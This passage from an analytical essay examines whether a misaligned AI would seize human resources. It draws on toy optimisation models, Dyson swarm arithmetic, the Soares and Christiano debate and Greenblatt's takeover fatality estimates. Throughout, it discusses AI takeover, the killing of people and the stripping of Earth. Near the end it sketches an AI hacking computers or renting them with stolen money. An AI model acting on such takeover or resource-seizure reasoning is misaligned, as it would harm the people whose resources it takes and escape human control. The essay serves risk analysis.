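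Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, with *V* = 4, *u* = 2 and Δ = 4*w*, but an agent can fall short of the theorem's condition and still take people's resources. Suppose the second region has only two 0s, and its other two bits are already X. Sparing the humans yields 1 + 4*w*, and burning two of their bits yields 2 + 2*w*, so the agent burns two whenever *w* is below 0.5. Theorem 3 guarantees that it will take something only when *w* is below 0.25, because Δ counts the loss of the entire region and the agent needs only half.

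Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a general result for *w* = 0. If each region has *m* bits and there are at least *m* 0s outside the human region, every optimal strategy burns all the human bits or all but one. A strategy that left two human bits unburned could be improved. If a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to improve its score. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bits in regions that it values, and it could have burned a human bit instead.

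This proof assumes that the agent is indifferent only to the human region. Its goal is for every bit outside that region to be a 1, so the human bits are the only ones it can burn without losing something it values.

### Adding spare fuel

The following extension uses the rules of the Bit Universe but was calculated for this report and isn't in the paper. If there is a third region with four bits of weight 0, which people don't care about either, the agent can burn those bits to turn all the 0s in the second region into 1s. It scores 4 there and keeps 4*w* from the human region. Burning a human bit would now lose *w* and gain nothing, so the agent spares all four 1s in the human region for any positive *w*, even a millionth.

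If *w* is exactly 0, the agent is indifferent between the spare bits and the human ones, so sparing the human region and burning it are both optimal. If the agent picked four of the eight bits to burn at random, it would have a 1 in 70 chance of leaving all the human bits alone, and on average it would burn two of them.

The spare bits help only if there are enough of them for the agent's goal. With two spare bits instead of four, an agent whose *w* is above 0 but below 0.5 burns both and then takes two human bits. With four spare bits but eight 0s to convert, it burns all the spare bits and the whole human region.

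The agent's choice also depends on how easily it can get the spare bits. Suppose they are further away, and the agent loses 0.1 utility for each one it fetches. It then burns the four human bits if *w* is below 0.1, because it values them at less than the 0.4 it would lose by fetching spare bits instead. Whether energy in space would be easy enough to obtain to serve as the spare bits is a physical question.

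Delay doesn't lower the agent's score in this model because only the final state counts. If the agent instead maximised the sum of its scores over all steps, it might not wait. For example, if the universe lasted 100 steps and the spare bits became available 10 steps late, burning a human bit at the start would gain about 10 and lose 100*w*. An agent with *w* below about 0.1 would do it, even though it could eventually have had everything it wanted without touching the human region.

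### When the agent does care

So far, both the people and the agent have wanted 1s. Suppose instead that a 1 is a field of wheat and a 0 is a pasture. The people in the human region have two of each and want to keep all four as they are. The agent values wheat there at some *w* between 0 and 1. It also has the second region with its four 0s and the four spare bits.

The agent that values wheat uses the spare energy to turn the second region into 1s. Then it burns one pasture for the energy to turn the other into wheat. The human region ends up with three fields of wheat and one patch of disorder, and both pastures are gone. An agent with *w* = 0 might have done the same, but it would have lost nothing by leaving the region alone. For the agent that values wheat, leaving the pastures alone is no longer among the best plans.

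Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this in general. If *w* is positive, every optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in the human region and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. They conclude that the agent either strips the region for other goals or reshapes it to suit its own values. They argue that neither outcome is likely to satisfy people, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

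Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems don't support the extra claim that human and machine preferences are independent. He also finds the case of the indifferent agent unsurprising, giving the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Since somebody has to choose *w*, he thinks the designers would naturally make it large and could easily do so.

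A large *w* would protect the people in the first example, who wanted 1s, but it would not protect the pastures. With *w* above 1, the agent would even give up some of its score in the second region to turn both pastures into wheat. The designers have to get the content of the goal right as well as its strength, and the Bit Universe provides no evidence about how hard that is. Thorstad's other arguments, about how well language models understand morality, are more relevant to that question than any theorem here.

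He also lists ways to make an agent less willing to trade one region against another. One is to cap its utility, but a cap is not enough by itself. The Bit Universe has finitely many bits, so the score is already capped, and the agent still burns the human region. Diminishing returns do help. If the third and fourth 1s in the second region are worth only 0.3 each, the threshold for *w* in the original eight-bit case drops from 0.5 to 0.15.

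Thorstad also suggests that the agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. Take the eight-bit case with *w* = 0, and suppose γ is 0.6 for burning the human region and 1 for sparing it. Burning then scores 2.4 and sparing scores 2, so the agent burns the region even though it estimates a 40 per cent chance that people would judge the act catastrophic. Multiplying by γ² instead lowers the score for burning to 1.44, so the agent spares the region. In his third version, the agent ignores any act whose γ is below a fixed level, which also prevents burning if that level is above 0.6. These changes are simple, as he claims, but they work only if the agent estimates γ well and its designers choose a strict enough rule.

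### An agent that can't find the best plan

A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, an online explanation of the paper, argued that nobody can prove instrumental convergence as a mathematical fact. Researchers can only build toy models in which it happens, then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter expected instrumental convergence to happen in a wide range of toy models.

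Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the agent in their model is close to omniscient, and that their results may have little bearing on what a limited system would find. They add that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region, a sufficiently powerful approximate one very likely would too, provided it could work out how.

An imperfect agent can also miss the harmless plan. In the version with four spare bits and *w* at 0.3, a perfect agent spares the humans. An agent that fails to notice the spare bits acts as it would in the original eight-bit case, where 0.3 is too low to protect the human region, and burns it. An agent that fails to notice that human bits are burnable leaves them alone at any *w*. Whether an agent's mistakes harm or spare humans depends on which plans are easier to find, and people's resources are usually the well-mapped ones, with roads and power lines already running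 to them.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study limited optimisation in a model where actions have uncertain outcomes. Designers can't write down everything they care about, so they give the agent an approximate goal that scores only outcomes. An untrained agent does little damage, because doing serious harm takes skill. A highly capable one finds extreme outcomes that score well on the approximate goal but badly on the real one. For at least some approximate goals, some intermediate level of optimisation leaves people better off than an untrained agent would. Marklund and colleagues call this result Goldilocks' Law.

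Their main theorem is about how much information the designers must supply for a capable agent to be safe. The number of bits is at least

(1/*p*) × *D*,

where *p* is the best average chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, and *D* measures the distance between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5 on a scale where the unrelated goal gets 0.001, and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 4 bits, and the designers need at least 4 million bits. That would fit into half a megabyte, so the theorem is alarming only if the real quantities are far more extreme. Marklund and colleagues think they are. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome could take terabytes, and that the designers would have to cover millions or billions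 of outcomes.

The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extended version lets clusters of similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different clusters are still unrelated. This assumption seems a poor description of a system that has learned from human writing, because such a system could infer a lot about new disasters from old ones.

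Still, their model shows that a badly chosen goal can be dangerous even when outcomes are uncertain. Theorems 2 and 3 don't require certainty either, if *V* and *u* are average scores. Neither model includes an agent that is wrong about the probabilities.

### Regions that aren't separate

Real regions affect one another. Smoke drifts and aquifers run under property lines, and an AI that doesn't value the valley's trees for their own sake may still have reason to keep them if felling them would flood its data centre. Indifference to a place in the model's sense is therefore rarer in reality than it looks.

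*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a similar result in a model without separate regions, so the conflict doesn't depend on them. In this model, people care about several features of the world, all of which draw on one limited stock of resources, but the designers include only some of them in the AI's goal. If the AI's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted feature falls to its minimum. This is because, if an omitted feature were above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

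One example is a system that recommends online content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the system's goal includes only revenue and quality. No feature can go below 0, and the sum of the squares of the four can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources, the total first rises to 20, when all four features stand at 5, and anyone who checked at that point would have thought the system a success. The total then falls to about 14, with revenue and quality at roughly 7 each and the other two at 0.

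Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the decline is avoidable in principle. The AI could hold the unmentioned features constant, or people could keep revising its goal. Revising the goal requires that the AI not waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. Otherwise, in the worst case, people can do no better than switch it off immediately.

### People who respond

Benson-Tilsen and Soares justify their result by saying that extra resources "can only lead to more freedom of action". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets out when this is true. Gaining new options can't make an agent's best option worse, as long as the old options stay available and keep their value. This condition can fail in practice, because acquiring something can take time, change the surroundings or provoke a response.

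Theorem 1 no longer holds, because it depends on a tie, and even the smallest net loss from entering the human region breaks the tie in people's favour. Theorems 2 and 3 still hold if *V* is what the agent gets after subtracting all such losses, but the losses may be large enough to reverse the answer. In the eight-bit case with *w* = 0, suppose that attacking the human region gives people a probability *q* of stopping the agent completely and leaving it with nothing. Burning is then worth 4 × (1 − *q*) on average, and sparing is worth 2, so an agent that cares nothing for people spares them if *q* is above 0.5. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that their model covers other agents only to the extent that the first agent can predict the results of its own actions. People who bargain or bluff are harder to include in the model.

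People might also be useful to the AI. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, points out that the model's agent doesn't consist of resources and its resources never wear out. A real AI runs on chips that fail, and it needs power stations, factories and repair crews that it may not fully understand. Neyer, who worked on data centre reliability at Google, recalls how hard it was to get a robot to reseat an optical cable. An AI that isn't sure where its supply chain ends might protect the people around it for fear of destroying something it needs. In the model's terms, stripping the human region would no longer be a cheap lunch, because the agent would lose resources it planned to use later.

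Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Neyer that this is a good argument against killing people suddenly but not against gradually automating their work away. He added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, expected an AI to depend on human-made chips only at first. Even while that dependence lasts, it protects some people much better than others. The AI needs the engineers who run its power station, and perhaps the farmers who feed them, but losing every orchard in the valley would not reduce its supply of spare parts.

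## If space holds plenty, would an AI leave Earth alone?

People the AI has no use for might still be safe if it found better supplies elsewhere and moved away. In the Bit Universe, four spare bits were enough to protect the human region from an agent that cared about it only slightly. In the real world, the spare resources would have to be the sunlight and rock beyond Earth, which are plentiful.

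The physicist Frank Tipler (2015), in *AI's Will Save Us All*, sees no reason for violence between humans and AIs, partly because they need different places. Humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs can expand into the whole universe. He predicts that they "will leave the Earth, and never look back", as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in a keynote speech covered in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, similarly expects AIs to realise that most resources lie outside our "thin film of biosphere". Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, accepts that people and AIs now compete for land, but thinks the competition will end once AIs find better energy sources in space. He expects a boundary like a treeline to form between them, with most of Earth on the human side.

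### How much sunlight Earth gets

The Sun gives off about 3.85 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts in all directions. Earth catches what falls on a disc with Earth's radius *R*, about 6,370 km, at a distance *d* of about 150 million km. Its share is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*:

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, or 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts. People use about 1.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of that amount. One second of the Sun's output would cover human energy use for nearly 700,000 years.

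Heat further strengthens the case for leaving Earth. Nearly all the energy used on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet can shed only by getting warmer. Adding 1 per cent to the energy that Earth absorbs from the Sun would warm it by about 0.7 degrees Celsius, and that 1 per cent is only about 65 times the energy people use now. An AI that wanted a million times human energy use would melt its machines if it ran them here, but in space it could keep adding radiators to shed the heat.

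The abundance of space is less impressive for solid material. Earth holds about half the mass of the four rocky planets, so an AI that wanted iron and silicon might not consider it negligible. Tipler himself expects AIs to colonise the Moon and Mars, or perhaps to take them apart. If they would take Mars apart despite the abundance elsewhere, something else would have to stop them from doing the same to Earth.

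### Why a large total may not help

A *Dyson swarm* is a very large number of solar collectors around the Sun that together capture much of its output. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big*, considers an AI that could build one. To leave Earth its sunlight, the AI would have to give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the energy it could collect. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't send strangers $77 just because he is rich. He could spend that much on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky thinks whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money before he had made three billion gifts of $77, and he could spend it on far more than three billion things.

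People would be asking the AI not to take sunlight they already have, rather than asking for a gift, so the comparison with Arnault may seem unfair. Arnault doesn't steal $77 from people either, but he has the law to fear and probably has scruples like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. An indifferent AI with a decisive advantage (enough power to take resources without effective resistance) would have no such fear or scruples.

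Benson-Tilsen and Soares give Tipler much the same answer. They say one would have to show not only that space holds far more energy, but also that stripping Earth would use more resources than it yields, which they think is implausible. Each square metre of land receives around 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds around 10<sup>8</sup> joules of chemical energy, or about ten days of sunlight.

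Across Earth's land area, living matter holds about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules of energy. That would cover human energy use for about 26 years, so it would be quite valuable to an AI with a power supply like ours. A complete Dyson swarm would collect the same amount of energy in 40 microseconds.

Even 40 microseconds' worth is a gain if it yields more than it takes to collect. But while machines are scarce, the AI has reason to use them where they yield the most. A robot that cuts down forests could instead build solar collectors, which might return far more. Once the AI has more machines than it needs for such projects, it may as well send some to the forest. Abundant resources in space could therefore delay an indifferent AI from stripping Earth without preventing it.

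Tipler's and Bardi's comparisons have the same problem. People do go back to the Rift Valley, where Kenya now gets much of its electricity from steam wells. Grass above the treeline is safe from trees because they can't grow there, but machines already work well on Earth.

### Leaving a gap for Earth

Suppose the AI does want Earth to keep its sunlight. One proposal is to build the swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun and leave a thin empty band in the plane of Earth's orbit. Seen from the Sun, Earth is about 0.005 degrees wide. A band of that width around the whole swarm would take up about 4 parts in 100,000 of its surface. The AI would lose that share of its output, and Earth would have daylight all year.

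An AI could not keep a band around the plane of Earth's orbit empty if its solar collectors orbited the Sun. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so a collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on every circuit, and one on an untilted orbit never leaves it. The AI would instead need collectors that hover on the pressure of sunlight. A mirror can hover this way only if it weighs no more than about 1.5 grams per square metre, whereas office paper weighs about 80.

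The band is also much too narrow. Its width would be right if the Sun were a point, but the Sun is more than 100 times as wide as Earth. From Earth, the band would look like a slit across the Sun's face, and less than 1 per cent of the usual light would get through. Earth needs a view of the whole disc. The light that travels from the disc to Earth forms a beam that narrows on the way. At Mercury's distance, 38.7 per cent of the way out, its radius in kilometres is

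0.613 × 696,000 + 0.387 × 6,370 ≈ 429,000,

where 696,000 km is the radius of the Sun. A permanent band wide enough for that beam takes up 429,000 / 57,900,000 of the swarm, or about 0.7 per cent. That is more than 170 times the original estimate.

Collectors that get out of the way are a better solution. The swarm then needs only a round window that follows Earth, which takes up

(429,000 / (2 × 57,900,000))² ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

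of its surface. Collectors could steer around the window with thrusters, or stay in their orbits and turn edge-on while they pass between Earth and the Sun. Each passage would take about five hours. Averaged over the whole swarm, a collector would lose about seven minutes of work a year. More collectors near Earth could catch most of the light that comes through the window and misses the planet, which would bring the loss down towards Yudkowsky's figure.

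| What the AI leaves for people | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent clear band | 7 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | $1.3 billion |
| A window that follows Earth | 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | $2.3 million |
| Only the light that hits Earth | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | $77 |
| Light to grow food for 8 billion people | 2 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 4 cents |

Yudkowsky remarks that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone's body going. The last row combines that total with the assumption that growing one watt of food takes 100 watts of light.

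Earth would also need protection from the swarm's waste heat. Almost all the energy that a swarm captures and uses will leave it as heat. If the swarm radiates evenly in all directions, Earth will receive about as much energy from this heat as it now gets from sunlight. Without a window to let sunlight through, the heat might keep the oceans from freezing, but plants would have no light. If there were a window, Earth would receive both sunlight and waste heat, and its temperature would rise by roughly 50 degrees Celsius. To prevent this, the AI would have to aim its radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit. Flat panels parallel to that plane would mostly do so, but this protection, too, would depend on somebody wanting it.

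A window in the swarm that lets sunlight reach Earth also needs upkeep. Collectors that fail or drift will no longer turn aside, and the sky will slowly darken if nobody replaces them. So the AI has to keep choosing to maintain the window for as long as the swarm exists.

*On Eating the Sun* describes a more extreme case, in which no window would help. It argues that an advanced AI would want the Sun more for its matter than for its power, because matter limits how many computers it can build. The essay predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, other machines and fuel, probably within 10,000 years. It argues that competition between AIs would speed this up, but that even a single cautious AI would do it, since it could convert the machines into something else later.

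People could survive even that if the AI supplied light. Lamps that gave Earth its present sunlight for a billion years would use about 5.5 × 10<sup>33</sup> joules. Fusing hydrogen releases about 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy, so, ignoring losses, the lamps would need about 4 trillionths of the Sun's mass. That is still a tiny amount, but running a lighting system for people would take more effort than leaving a hole in the AI's own system to let sunlight through.

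### A price that slight concern could pay

An AI that cared about people only a little might spare them, because it would give up so little by doing so. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, argued about this in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*

Soares disputed the idea that an utterly indifferent AI might leave humanity alone. He wrote that it wouldn't have to choose between the biosphere and the Sun because it could harvest both. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and he thought the AI would find it easier to get rid of them than to guard against the second one. He noted that horse numbers collapsed when cars arrived, and that the remaining horses are here because some people like having them around. But he thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that would last as it became more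 capable, was almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values.

Christiano replied that he put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at about 50 per cent, not 99, and that the post did a poor job of explaining why it wasn't 1 per cent. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Even a tiny preference about people would outweigh a gain that small. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more on the environment, on the fates of fictional characters, and on honouring gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist.

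Christiano's fractions are smaller than some in the table because he is counting everything the AI could ever reach, including other stars. On that scale, the window for Earth's sunlight is negligible, and the AI's main loss comes from delay. An AI that builds industry as fast as it can will wreck the climate long before it finishes a swarm, and Christiano thinks this is a more important danger than lost sunlight. He guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year. The universe's expansion carries galaxies out of reach over billions of years, so a patient AI delayed by a month would lose well under a billionth of them.

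An impatient AI would lose more from a delay. If it values each year's results 10 per cent less than the previous year's, a month's delay reduces the total value it expects by about 0.8 per cent, which is about 8 million times as much as a billionth.

Soares conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, and he did not claim high confidence that people would be denied a small future on some spare asteroid. But he said that his post was only about an AI that did not care at all, and neither man disputes that people would probably die in that case. Another commenter weakened his point about rival superintelligences by noting that the AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent guards to every human being. Guards would make killing people unnecessary, though an indifferent AI would have no reason to provide them.

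The two men disagree mainly about psychology. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, and that an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it in many ways. He considered total indifference a less likely cause of mass death than war between AIs, a weak AI that kills people in order to win, or an AI with specific wishes about Earth. Even if sparing people takes few resources, that does little to protect them in any of these cases. An AI at war, for example, may badly need a few days' lead, even if a few days don't matter over the long run.

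### How slight is slight?

An AI can care "a little" about people in two different ways, and only one gets easier to satisfy as resources grow.

Let *R* be all the resources the AI could have, *e* the part it gives up to spare Earth, and *b* the value it places on Earth's survival. If the AI values every unit of resources equally, it makes the same comparison as the AI in the valley and spares Earth if

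*b* > *e*.

*R* doesn't appear here, so a bigger universe doesn't help. Now suppose that each doubling of resources is worth the same to the AI, so that its score is the natural logarithm of its resources plus *b* for sparing Earth. It then spares Earth if

*b* > ln *R* − ln(*R* − *e*) ≈ *e* / *R*.

If *R* is the Sun's output and *e* is the light that falls on Earth, the AI would spare Earth as long as *b* exceeds 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Doubling its resources is worth 0.69 on this scale, so the AI would spare Earth even if it valued that doubling a billion times as much as sparing Earth.

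For the AI that values every unit of resources equally, abundance in space can even increase the danger to people, because a delay loses it a fraction of everything it could reach. If that is several billion galaxies, losing a billionth means losing several galaxies. In a comment on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would give up at most 8 million stars to spare 8 billion people. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so this AI would kill everyone if sparing them meant losing even one such galaxy.

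Christiano's argument therefore needs an AI whose concern grows as fast as its wealth. People often have this kind of concern. Few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. Calling this concern slight is misleading, since it outweighs a hundred billion stars. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter and valued each additional star as much as the last would need an enormous *b* to behave the same way.

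### Where concern might come from

Heylighen thinks language models absorb values from human writing, and these may include some respect for the weak. Commenting on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argues that humans care a little about the preferences of agents they deal with, even powerless ones. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human data, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might give AIs similar scruples. It compares them to the reluctance most people would feel about letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out. Such scruples would make an AI leave existing humans alone, which is what the abundance argument needs, even though they would not make it create humans if there were none.

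An AI might also spare humans because it expects something in return. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research notes, suggests that an AI might one day meet aliens who would give it something in return for keeping humanity alive. He also considers acausal trade, in which agents that can never communicate each do something the other wants because they expect the other to reason the same way. In the comments, he attributes about 60 per cent of his hope for slight concern to both kinds of trade and 40 per cent to the AI's own values. Both kinds of trade are weak grounds for hope, because nobody has encountered such aliens and Soares said that one popular version of the acausal argument had looked like mumbo jumbo to him whenever he examined it.

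Even if an AI does end up caring about something, it may not care about people. The Bit Universe agent that cared about wheat ploughed up the pastures. Soares makes the same point about humans who protect the environment. With enough power, they might redesign nature to end the suffering of wild animals, or to suit their own taste, and the animals that live there now might not survive the changes. An AI that liked something about humans might prefer a copy that needed fewer resources or was more cheerful.

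It can also be unclear what it means to respect a creature's wishes. Someone who is kind to rats may realise that it isn't clear what a rat wants, or that the kindness was for an idealised rat. People can say what they want, which gives a well-meaning AI much more information. But they want different things, and what they ask for under pressure may not be what they would choose otherwise.

If an AI can keep people alive with a billionth of its resources, even a slight preference for doing so might be enough to save them. A slight preference for some other project could just as easily lead it to cover Earth with data centres or restore the forests of the Eocene. Christiano acknowledges that a tiny preference could go either way. When so few resources are involved, the outcome depends on the AI's preferences about Earth, which we can't infer from the size of the solar system.

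### The estimates

In comments under Soares's post, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people. If it did, he put the chance of full extinction at two in three. He later lowered the 50 per cent estimate to 20 per cent.

In his Redwood Research notes, which he calls low-effort and very speculative, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25 per cent and expects about half of all people to die, again assuming a takeover. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month and would use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least slight motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that slight motivation fails anyway because of impatience, a race between AIs or neglect. People and organisations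 are bad at acting on tiny priorities, and an AI might be too. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that slight motivation exists and is enough.

After some adjustments, Greenblatt attributes about 15 percentage points of his estimate of extinction risk to industrial growth. He adds about 5 for killing during the takeover and 4 for AIs that want people dead or changed beyond recognition.

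The estimate depends almost entirely on the 85 per cent chance that an AI would care at least a little. The reader with the star example accepts the argument's structure but puts that chance at only 10 to 15 per cent. If it is 12 per cent instead of 85, the chance that slight motivation exists and is enough falls from about 70 per cent to about 10. No experiment has measured anything close to the chance that an AI would care, since it concerns what an AI would want after it had taken over and had time to reflect.

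Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees with the shape of the estimate. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back. Expanding industry could kill people passively only if they lost all power almost at once. That seems right for any AI that people can still hurt, and it means much of the danger comes from the struggle before anyone builds a swarm rather than from competition for sunlight.

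### Survival and a good life

The ways of keeping people alive that use the fewest resources are also the worst to live with. Greenblatt notes that an AI that cared slightly about people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in shelters. It might instead scan their brains and run them as software, using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. He doesn't count this as death if the people agree to it, or would agree on reflection. A commenter replied that someone who must choose between death, a bare shelter and a comfortable simulation has not consented in a very meaningful way.

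Yudkowsky's 800 billion watts would keep 8 billion bodies running, but people now use more than 20 times as much energy, for heating, transport, hospitals and everything else. An AI that provided only what bodies need would prevent extinction but still take nearly all the energy people use. By the definition of a resource conflict, this would be one of the largest imaginable.

The AI in the star example would give up millions of stars to avoid killing people, but it would never hand them one to use, because it values a star in human hands at 10 points and a star in its own at 1,000. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful, arguing that an AI secure in its power could let people flourish within whatever resources it allotted them while giving up little itself. People would have no say in the allotment. Soares and Christiano agree that losing control of the future would be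 a disaster even if everybody lived.

### Plenty, limited demand and concern

If an AI has open-ended demand for resources and no concern for people, abundance in space will at best delay its use of Earth. It will probably start with whichever resources yield the most for the effort, which may well be in space, and turn to Earth later.

Limited demand doesn't protect people by itself either. An AI that needed twice the energy people use today could get it from about a million square kilometres of solar panels on Earth, roughly twice the area of Spain, so it would have no reason to build near Mercury. It would put the panels where land was easiest to take. Most people would survive, but those who lived on that land would lose it.

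Even slight concern for people makes a large difference when an AI's demand is limited. As with the spare bits, if a harmless supply can meet the AI's whole goal, a small weight on people's interests is enough to outweigh the convenience of taking their resources. This makes limited demand with some concern the safest of the combinations.

If an AI's demand for resources is open-ended, its concern for people must meet much stricter conditions. That concern must grow with the AI's wealth, persist after the AI reflects on its values, and be directed at people as they are and what they want. The AI must also be patient and have no rivals that would punish a delay. Under those conditions, the abundance of space helps because sparing Earth means giving up only a tiny share of the total resources. Without that abundance, people would need an AI that valued them about as much as its main goal.

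But a supply is plentiful for an AI only if the AI can reach it. An AI without rockets in the dry valley can use no more of the Sun's 3.85 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts than the farmers can.

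## What would an AI do before it can reach resources beyond Earth?

Suppose the AI in the valley is willing to run its computers on sunlight from space, but needs thirty years to build the machinery. Its computers still need cooling this summer, and if that takes the water an orchard depends on, one summer can be enough to kill the trees. So even if the AI's long-run plan is harmless, it could harm people before it can carry out that plan.

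Island Problem's *Abundance*, a short web page about competition between AIs, argues that abundance may not prevent conflict, because it takes time to create and resources on Earth are faster to reach than resources in space. The page doesn't estimate how long the gap would be, and the strength of the objection depends on whether it is two years or fifty.

### Taking and substituting

What happens to the farmers in the meantime depends on whether an AI can take what people hold, by force, theft, fraud or pumping water before anyone can object, and whether it can obtain a substitute, such as the closed cooling loop. It could gain either ability first.

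Suppose, again with invented figures, that the expansion is worth $100 million to the AI. If the AI can take the farms' water, this costs it $10 million. If the water court or its owners can stop it, an attempt costs an average of $150 million in fines and lost work. A closed loop costs $25 million, but if nobody has yet worked out how to build one, the AI can spare the farms only by giving up the $100 million expansion. As before, the farms would lose 3 million cubic metres of water, and the AI counts each cubic metre as a cost of *w* dollars.

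| Can it take the water? | Can it build a substitute? | Taking against sparing ($ million) | The farms keep their water if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 150 + 3*w* against 100 | *w* is 0 or more |
| No | Yes | 150 + 3*w* against 25 | *w* is 0 or more |
| Yes | Yes | 10 + 3*w* against 25 | *w* is above 5 |
| Yes | No | 10 + 3*w* against 100 | *w* is above 30 |

An AI with *w* at 10 spares the farms in every case except the last. If it learns to build the loop before it learns to get around the water court, the farms lose no water. If an AI with the same values learns to get around the court first, it pumps until the loop is ready, and by then the trees are dead.

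The substitute's price may fall gradually. If it starts at $100 million and drops by a fifth each year, the AI with *w* = 10 switches when the price falls below $40 million, after a little over four years.

An AI that can neither substitute for a resource nor take it has to abandon its plan or persuade people to help. Most systems are roughly in this position now. People are also fairly safe from an AI that can substitute but not take, even if it cares nothing for them. But the same AI can fall in different rows of the table for different resources. It might be able to steal computing time long before it could seize a field and keep it from the farmer who owns it.

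### What data centres use now

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The 2025 figure is an average of 55 gigawatts, and only about 0.3 per cent of all the energy people use.

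The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that electricity demand from data centres rose 17 per cent in 2025, while total electricity demand rose 3 per cent. Data centres still accounted for only about a thirteenth of the world's extra demand, because they started from a small share. The load is much heavier in some places. The largest data centre now under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households.

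Water is even more local. Li and colleagues estimated in 2023 that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used about 700,000 litres of fresh water for cooling, enough to cover one hectare of orchard to a depth of 7 centimetres. Newer models take far more computing, but the farmers' chances depend on how much water their own aquifer holds and who else is pumping from it, so a world total would be of little use in judging them.

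Memory chips are scarce because factories can make only so many a year. A chip that goes into an AI server can't also go into a laptop or a hospital scanner. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), an analysis of how fast automated industry could grow, suggests that RAM, a computer's working memory, is a good indicator of what a "speed crunch" looks like.

People decide who gets these resources today. Executives order the chips, utilities choose whom to connect, and water authorities grant the permits. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025. The IEA expects that spending to rise by 75 per cent in 2026 and notes that the pace depends on the returns investors expect. Today's figures therefore reflect how much hardware people are willing to build for AI and aren't evidence of what an AI would take if it could choose.

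Better software is an early substitute for more electricity because it lets a computer do the same task with less. The IEA finds that electricity use per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, but total use still rose as more people used AI. An AI with open-ended demand would also use the savings to do more.

### From chips to land

An AI that directed its own growth would probably need chips first, then electricity to run them, water to cool them, and land for power stations and factories. It would need these before it could build much in space.

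An AI would probably take existing chips before trying to find a substitute, because a chip factory is among the hardest things in the world to copy. Millions of computers are already connected to the internet, and an AI could break into them or rent them with stolen money. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, mentions that AI models have become good enough at hacking for the US government to restrict exports of one of them for a time. At first, the AI would also get electricity through the stolen computers. Water and land are harder to take because someone has to drill or put up fences on site, and for now an AI would have to hire people to do that.

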